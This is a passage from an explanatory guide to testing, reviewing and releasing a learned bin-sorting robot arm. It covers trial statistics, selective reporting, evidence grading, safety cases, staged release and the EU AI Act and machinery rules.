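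### What no count covers

**Changed conditions.** These calculations apply only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose 300 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at 1%, and a new type of carton then makes up 5% of the arm's work. If nobody has tested that carton, the arm could fail on every one, so the overall bound rises to about 6%.

Trials that reuse an object are dependent, so repeating one adds less information than testing a new object. If 300 clean trials used only ten types of jar, the company has good evidence about those ten, but only a sample of ten for jar types in general. The zero-failure bound for that sample is 26%, so the arm could fail every time on more than a quarter of all jar types.

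In their picking tests for *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui and colleagues ran 250 trials with 25 objects, ten for each, and reported a success rate of 83.2% ± 7.9%. Treating all 250 as independent would give a 95% margin of only about 4.6 points. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

n/[1 + (k − 1)c]

where k is the number of repeats per object and c is the correlation between results for the same object. With an illustrative c of 0.3, these 250 trials would be worth about 68 independent ones.

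Trials can also affect each other through the robot, for example when a motor heats up. Mahboob and colleagues switched their small arm off and on again for each trial and let it cool for at least a minute. This makes the trials more independent but would add at least five hours to 300 trials. Cooling could also hide failures that occur only when the arm is hot, as it may be for much of a shift at the packing station. The company should therefore run some long sessions without breaks and analyse each session as a single unit.

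Retraining a policy changes its weights, so the count of clean trials restarts at zero. *Physical AI* notes that developers must also recheck SureSim's correction, which holds only for the policies and conditions measured.

Starting again after every failure also gives a policy more chances to pass by luck. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the company retrains it after each failed attempt without improving it, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 40%, which is another reason to count every attempt.

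## Reviewing the evidence and deciding on release

Someone other than the engineers who tuned the bin-sorting arm should decide whether it may start work. This reviewer receives a test report, the log it is based on and a deadline. The reviewer should check that the company still plans to ship the tested policy before studying videos of it.

### What to check, and in what order

The reviewer starts with the deployment claim, in the wording the company fixed before the trials. "The arm sorts our stock correctly at least 85% of the time" and "the arm is safe beside a worker" need different evidence, and a report can give results for one and then claim the other in its summary. If the wording changed after the results came in, the reviewer should ask who changed it and why.

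Next, the reviewer compares the report with the list of 200 numbered trials that the company registered with an outsider before testing began, and looks for any trial without an outcome. The outsider should also disclose how many lists the company has registered, because a company that registered four series of trials could report one accurately and omit the other three.

The fingerprint of the weights in every reported trial should match that of the file that will run on the arm. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as engineers compressing each weight from 16 bits to 8 to make the policy run faster on the station's computer. The compressed policy can act differently, so the company has to test it as a new version. In this illustration, the company wants to ship a compressed version 12.

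| Evidence | What the company tested | Does it apply to the compressed version? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated trials | Version 12, fine-tuned for the simulator | No, the weights differ twice over |
| 200 trials in the guarded cell | Version 12 before compression | Only if new trials show that compression changed little |
| 50 stop tests | The safety controller, with scripted movements | Yes, if the guard settings, gripper and load are the same |

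The reviewer then draws a random sample of trials and scores them from the raw recordings, without looking at the recorded outcomes. If 10 of the 200 outcomes are wrong, a sample of 30 has an 81% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 51 has a 95% chance. About 2% of the labels in Cowling's set of physical trials needed correcting. At that rate, 4 of the 200 would be wrong, and a sample of 30 would miss them all about half the time. The reviewer should also watch every trial that someone stopped, excluded or repeated, because classifying those took judgement.

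A report that relies on simulation needs paired trials that measure the claimed property. The company must freeze the simulator settings before running them.

Finally, the reviewer checks the hazards that remain open. Engineers often rank these by a *risk priority number*, the product of scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, points out that a catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 1 and 1 gets the same number as a mild one with scores of 1, 1 and 10. Kolhar, who tests humanoid robots for a living, gives this criticism as his own opinion, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The reviewer should therefore read the severity scores separately. For each hazard that could injure the worker, the record should name the evidence or device that deals with it, or the manager who accepted the remaining risk.

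### How an authentic log can support a misleading report

A company can report results selectively without deleting or altering any trial. Suppose the company ran 50 trials in each of four kinds of light and got these results.

| Light | Trials | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps, dull daylight and bright daylight | 150 | 144 | 96% |
| Low sun | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 174 | 87% |

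The report might include the claim that the arm "succeeded in 96% of trials under normal lighting". All 150 trials took place, and the hash chain confirms that nobody changed their records. But the declared operating conditions also include low sun, which the claim omits without explanation. Singh and colleagues warn about this problem in reports that leave out failed scenarios, even when every remaining record is authentic.

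The company could argue that 87% is too pessimistic, since low sun may reach the tray for only half an hour a day. This argument is reasonable if the company makes it openly, reports both rates, and weights them by how often each kind of light occurs.

Changing the scoring rule can have the same effect. If the engineers count a jar that touched the correct bin and then fell out as a success, they can raise the success rate without altering the log. The reviewer should therefore recalculate the main result from the raw data, using the registered list and the registered rule. If the results differ, the reviewer should send the report back. Singh and colleagues note, however, that an honest but biased interpretation can pass every technical check on the record.

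### The weakest-link rule

After these checks, the reviewer usually has good evidence on some points and poor evidence on others. Singh and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. They describe 15 kinds of evidence, called dimensions, such as timing, containment, reproducibility and agreement between simulated and real results. The reviewer grades each one for the particular claim:

- *Strong* evidence consists of documented measurements and records that others can review.
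- *Moderate* evidence is plausible and documented, but its validation is incomplete.
- *Weak* evidence is partial or indirect, or depends on undocumented settings.
- *Absent* means that the claim needs evidence which does not exist.

If the reviewer cannot tell, the rule treats the evidence as absent. The grade of claim D is then

L(D) = the lowest e(d) among all d in Rel(D)

where e(d) is the grade of dimension d. Rel(D) is the set of necessary dimensions, meaning those whose failure would by itself defeat the argument for the claim.

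Singh and colleagues grade the evidence for their hypothetical VLA, whose developers claim that it can safely share a workspace with people, as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Strong | The simulator's full state is on record |
| Control over conditions | Strong | Scripts vary the scenes and interventions |
| Scale | Strong | Many simulations run in parallel |
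| Transfer to the real robot | Moderate | Paired trials cover ordinary tasks |
| Contact and motor behaviour | Weak | Nobody validated the contact forces |
| Timing | Weak | Nobody validated the delay between image and action under load |
| Attacks and faults | Weak | No trial included trigger objects or false depth readings |

Safe work beside people needs all of the last three, so the claim is weak. Running ten times as many simulations would improve only the scale, which is already strong. Validating the contact forces would raise the grade only once the developers had also dealt with timing and attacks.

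The rule also helps a reviewer decide where to look for exaggeration. Inflating a high grade cannot raise the overall grade, so anyone who wants a better verdict has to inflate all the lowest grades or remove those dimensions from the necessary set. Singh and colleagues require a reason for including or excluding each dimension, and a low grade is not a valid reason to exclude one. For the bin-sorting arm, the reviewer should spend more time on the force measurements than on the 10,000 simulated trials.

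### What the grade leaves out

The grades are ordered categories, so "moderate" does not mean twice as safe as "weak", and neither corresponds to a probability of injury. They are based on judgement, not new experiments, so nobody knows whether different reviewers would reach the same grades or whether robots with better grades injure fewer people.

Taking the minimum also discards information. A robot with one weak dimension gets the same overall grade as a robot with seven, although the second needs far more work. Strong grades in every dimension do not prove the claim either, because parts that are sound separately can fail in combination. For example, engineers might connect an accurate model of the arm to a simulator with the wrong clock.

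The alternative is to keep a separate grade for each factor, as earlier work on the credibility of simulations did. Singh and colleagues keep all the grades too, and use the lowest only to limit how strong the conclusion can be. Their approach seems better because engineers need the separate grades to choose their next test, while a manager who sees only those grades may let five strong ones outweigh a weak one for contact force.

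### When a guard changes the claim

The company can sometimes replace a claim about the policy with a claim about a device that limits it. Suppose an independent safety controller limits the bin-sorting arm's speed to 0.25 m/s. With an effective mass of 4 kg and a hand stiffness of 40,000 N/m, the earlier spring model gives a peak force of 100 N. If the permitted force is 140 N, the claim that the arm cannot hit a free hand too hard no longer depends on whether the policy can tell a glove from a carton.

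Under the weakest-link rule, the guard changes which dimensions are necessary. Reviewers now need evidence that the speed limit is low enough, that the controller measures speed correctly and reacts in time, and that it can override the motors. They can leave out the policy's perception only if the guard does not depend on it.

Singh and colleagues ask that the evidence for a guard include the assumptions behind any proof, a record of each activation, response times, and results of tests in which someone deliberately commanded a violation. Some of these tests should use dirty or failing sensors and count needless interventions as well as missed ones, since staff may be tempted to bypass a guard that keeps stopping the arm for no reason.

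The sorting claim still needs trials of the policy, now at the lower speed, because a guard that prevented all movement would make the arm safe but unable to sort.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to evidence. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars and mobile robots, is built around one. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in which each claim branches into narrower claims, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. A short safety case for the bin-sorting arm might look like this:

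- The arm does not seriously injure a worker at the packing station.
  - A blow to a free hand stays below the force limit. *Evidence:* tests of the speed limit and force measurements on the dummy hand.
  - A trapped hand is not crushed. *Evidence:* clamping tests at the highest motor force.
  - Broken glass does not reach the worker. *Evidence:* drop tests with the station's screen in place.
  - The limits hold after a restart, a computer fault or an update. *Evidence:* fault tests, repeated after each change.
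  - *Assumption:* only the worker's hands and forearms come within reach of the arm.

The assumption that only hands will enter the arm's path deserves the most attention. A worker who bends down to pick up a lid may put their face in the path, and a force that is acceptable for a hand could seriously injure a face. The company would have to add a barrier or find evidence that the arm is harmless to a face too. Without the written argument, the reviewer might have seen good test results for every hand position and overlooked the risk to a worker's head.

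Weak evidence can be hard to notice in a tidy argument, so the reviewer still has to grade the evidence at the end of each branch. A safety case also differs from certification, in which an outside body formally attests that a product meets stated requirements.

### Bharadhwaj's specification sheet

Most of these methods start from hazards that engineers have listed. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, proposed relying more on people's judgement of the robot's behaviour. Auditors would divide each run into short stretches and mark each one as acceptable or not. A stretch could fail because it was unsafe or because the robot did not do what people wanted, for instance if it dropped a cup it should have handed over.

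The auditors would average their marks for each task and record the results on a specification sheet supplied with the robot, so that a buyer could see which tasks to avoid. In an illustration, one task scores 0.87 ± 0.11 and another 0.52 ± 0.08, where the margin is the spread between auditors.

Bharadhwaj also wanted auditors to take part in reinforcement learning. If they rejected a stretch of training, the training program would switch to a different reward function. He said this was not yet practical because people cannot watch a robot for days, a changing reward makes learning harder, and someone has to devise sensible alternative rewards in advance.

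Parts of the proposal resemble later practice, though it may not have influenced the later projects. In the RoboDojo benchmark, three people score each physical trial, and RobAuditor gives a verdict on individual robot actions. Vision-language models can do some of the monitoring. Switching rewards does not apply directly to the bin-sorting policy, which learned from demonstrations.

The company's specification sheet is still a good idea, but it should not report an average. If the auditors divide a 30-second trial into 15 stretches and the arm hits the hand hard in one of them, the trial scores 14 out of 15, or 93%, and a buyer might think the robot is fairly safe. For each task, the sheet should instead list the hardest contact, the number of trials and the conditions tested. The spread between auditors is also worth reporting, but it measures only how much the auditors disagreed, not how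 much the robot's behaviour varied.

### Releasing the arm in stages

The reviewer can approve a narrower claim than the company asked for and widen it as evidence accumulates. For each move to a new stage, Singh and colleagues want a statement of which new assumption is under test and which controls limit the consequences if that assumption is wrong.

In *shadow running*, the policy receives live camera images and computes commands, but its commands never reach the motors. At the packing station, a person could steer the arm remotely while the policy runs. The company would learn how often the policy's commands come late, how often a camera shows something unlike the test objects, and whether the guard would have blocked any commands. It would not learn whether the policy can sort, because the person's movements determine what the camera records, as in stored demonstrations.

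During supervised work, the policy moves the arm at reduced speed while a supervisor stands ready to stop it. Kolhar recommends recording and reviewing every human intervention as a possible sign of where the policy is weak. If the number of stops falls but the weights have not changed, the policy has not improved. The worker may have learned to avoid its mistakes, or the supervisor may have stopped paying attention.

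The arm can then work without a supervisor under restricted conditions, such as cartons only, one trained worker and a blind over the window. The blind blocks the low sun that caused many of the failures in the illustration, and costs much less than a better policy. The company should lift one restriction at a time so it can tell which change caused any new problems.

Before each stage begins, the company should write down how much incident-free operation the arm needs to advance and which events would send it back a stage. Otherwise, a manager under pressure could explain away an afternoon of poor results.

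### When to test again

An approval covers one version of the machine in one set of conditions. The company can decide in advance which changes reopen it.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained or compressed policy | The full physical trial plan, with scenes the engineers have not seen |
| New gripper, heavier load or higher speed | Stop tests, force measurements and paired trials |
| Moved camera or new lamp | Sorting trials in each kind of light |
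| New type of product | Trials with that product before it enters the tray |
| New safety software or guard settings | Fault tests and stop tests |
| Hard contact, or a rise in stops | An investigation, with the arm back under supervision |

After each round, the record should state which claims still hold and which the company has withdrawn. For example, a new lamp might lead the company to suspend the sorting claim for a day without affecting the limit on contact force.

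Robots that learn during work make release decisions difficult, because each correction can produce a new policy. The company can avoid this problem by freezing the weights, collecting the corrections and testing them together as one update. Kolhar warns that in fleets whose robots share what they learn, one compromised robot can send harmful updates to the rest. He recommends testing the method that combines the updates as well as the resulting policy.

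### European rules on logs and machines

Even if the reviewer is satisfied, the company might not be legally allowed to sell or use the arm. In the European Union, this depends mainly on the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Both articles concern the working product. The Act's separate rules on technical documentation cover records of earlier tests and require test logs and signed, dated test reports.

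*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules, which include Articles 12 and 19.

| High-risk AI systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

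The amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so most of the AI Act, including Articles 12 and 19, no longer applies to it directly. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lawmakers wanted to prevent overlaps with the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must instead add the relevant AI requirements to that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt. These rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

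The amendment also clarifies which AI systems count as *safety components*, which matters for the high-risk label. A system counts if it has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network that detects hands and slows the arm would qualify. Automation alone is not a safety function, but Mondaq reports that a system also counts if its failure could endanger health and safety. The company should therefore get legal advice before it assumes that the sorting policy falls outside the category.

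Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change for leaving machinery in a "two-year limbo". It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties in areas such as data governance and quality management. That is correct for those areas, but the regulation does have some rules for software that changes its own behaviour.

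That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to log interventions and the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and the log must be available for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. They must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. Authorities can request these records to check that the machine complies.

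A policy with frozen weights may not count as self-evolving. The retention duties also focus on safety software, so a company that kept only the legal minimum might not know what the sorting policy commanded just before an injury, and for that reason it should keep the fuller record.

### Regulatory sandboxes and tests in real conditions

A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a product under an agreed plan. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to set one up, alone or with others. The authority writes an exit report describing the activities and results, and the company can later use this report as evidence that it complies with the Act. Participants remain liable for harm they cause during the tests. For high-risk AI in machinery, Article 57 applies only once the Machinery Regulation incorporates the AI Act's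 requirements.

Taking part in a sandbox does not validate a robot technically. Suppose the agreed plan has a robot arm sort cartons for three months but includes no force sensor. The company could follow the plan perfectly and receive a favourable exit report without anyone measuring how hard the arm hits a hand. Singh and colleagues therefore separate evidence about the process from evidence about the machine. They also worry that companies may apply in the country with the least demanding sandbox, but say this possibility needs study. A reviewer can use an exit report to find out what the company tested, and then ask for the measurements.

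Article 60 allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. The company needs an approved test plan and, generally, the informed consent of the people involved, and the test normally lasts no more than six months. The EU amendment extends this option to AI in more products. For products in Section B, which now includes machinery, each member state decides whether to allow such tests. Before allowing them, it must adopt a framework with its own safeguards. The rules for a field trial at the packing station may therefore depend on the country.

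### Standards for arms and walking robots

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its installation, so the company needs both for the packing station. Meeting the standard is good evidence about stops, speed limits and guards, but it does not show that the policy can recognise a glove. Kolhar considers the 2025 revision real progress but reports that safety researchers still see gaps for AI-driven humanoids and for mobile robots that handle objects.

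Under EU law, if a company follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements that standard covers. The presumption does not extend to other requirements.

The publication date of the safety standard for walking robots is unclear. Kolhar writes that ISO published ISO 25785-1, the first safety standard for two-legged robots, in May 2025, but the ISO panel that Mint describes does not expect to publish its stability standard until 2028. The earlier date may refer to a draft. If a supplier claims that its humanoid complies with ISO 25785-1, the buyer should check ISO's catalogue to see whether the standard is final and ask which version the supplier used.
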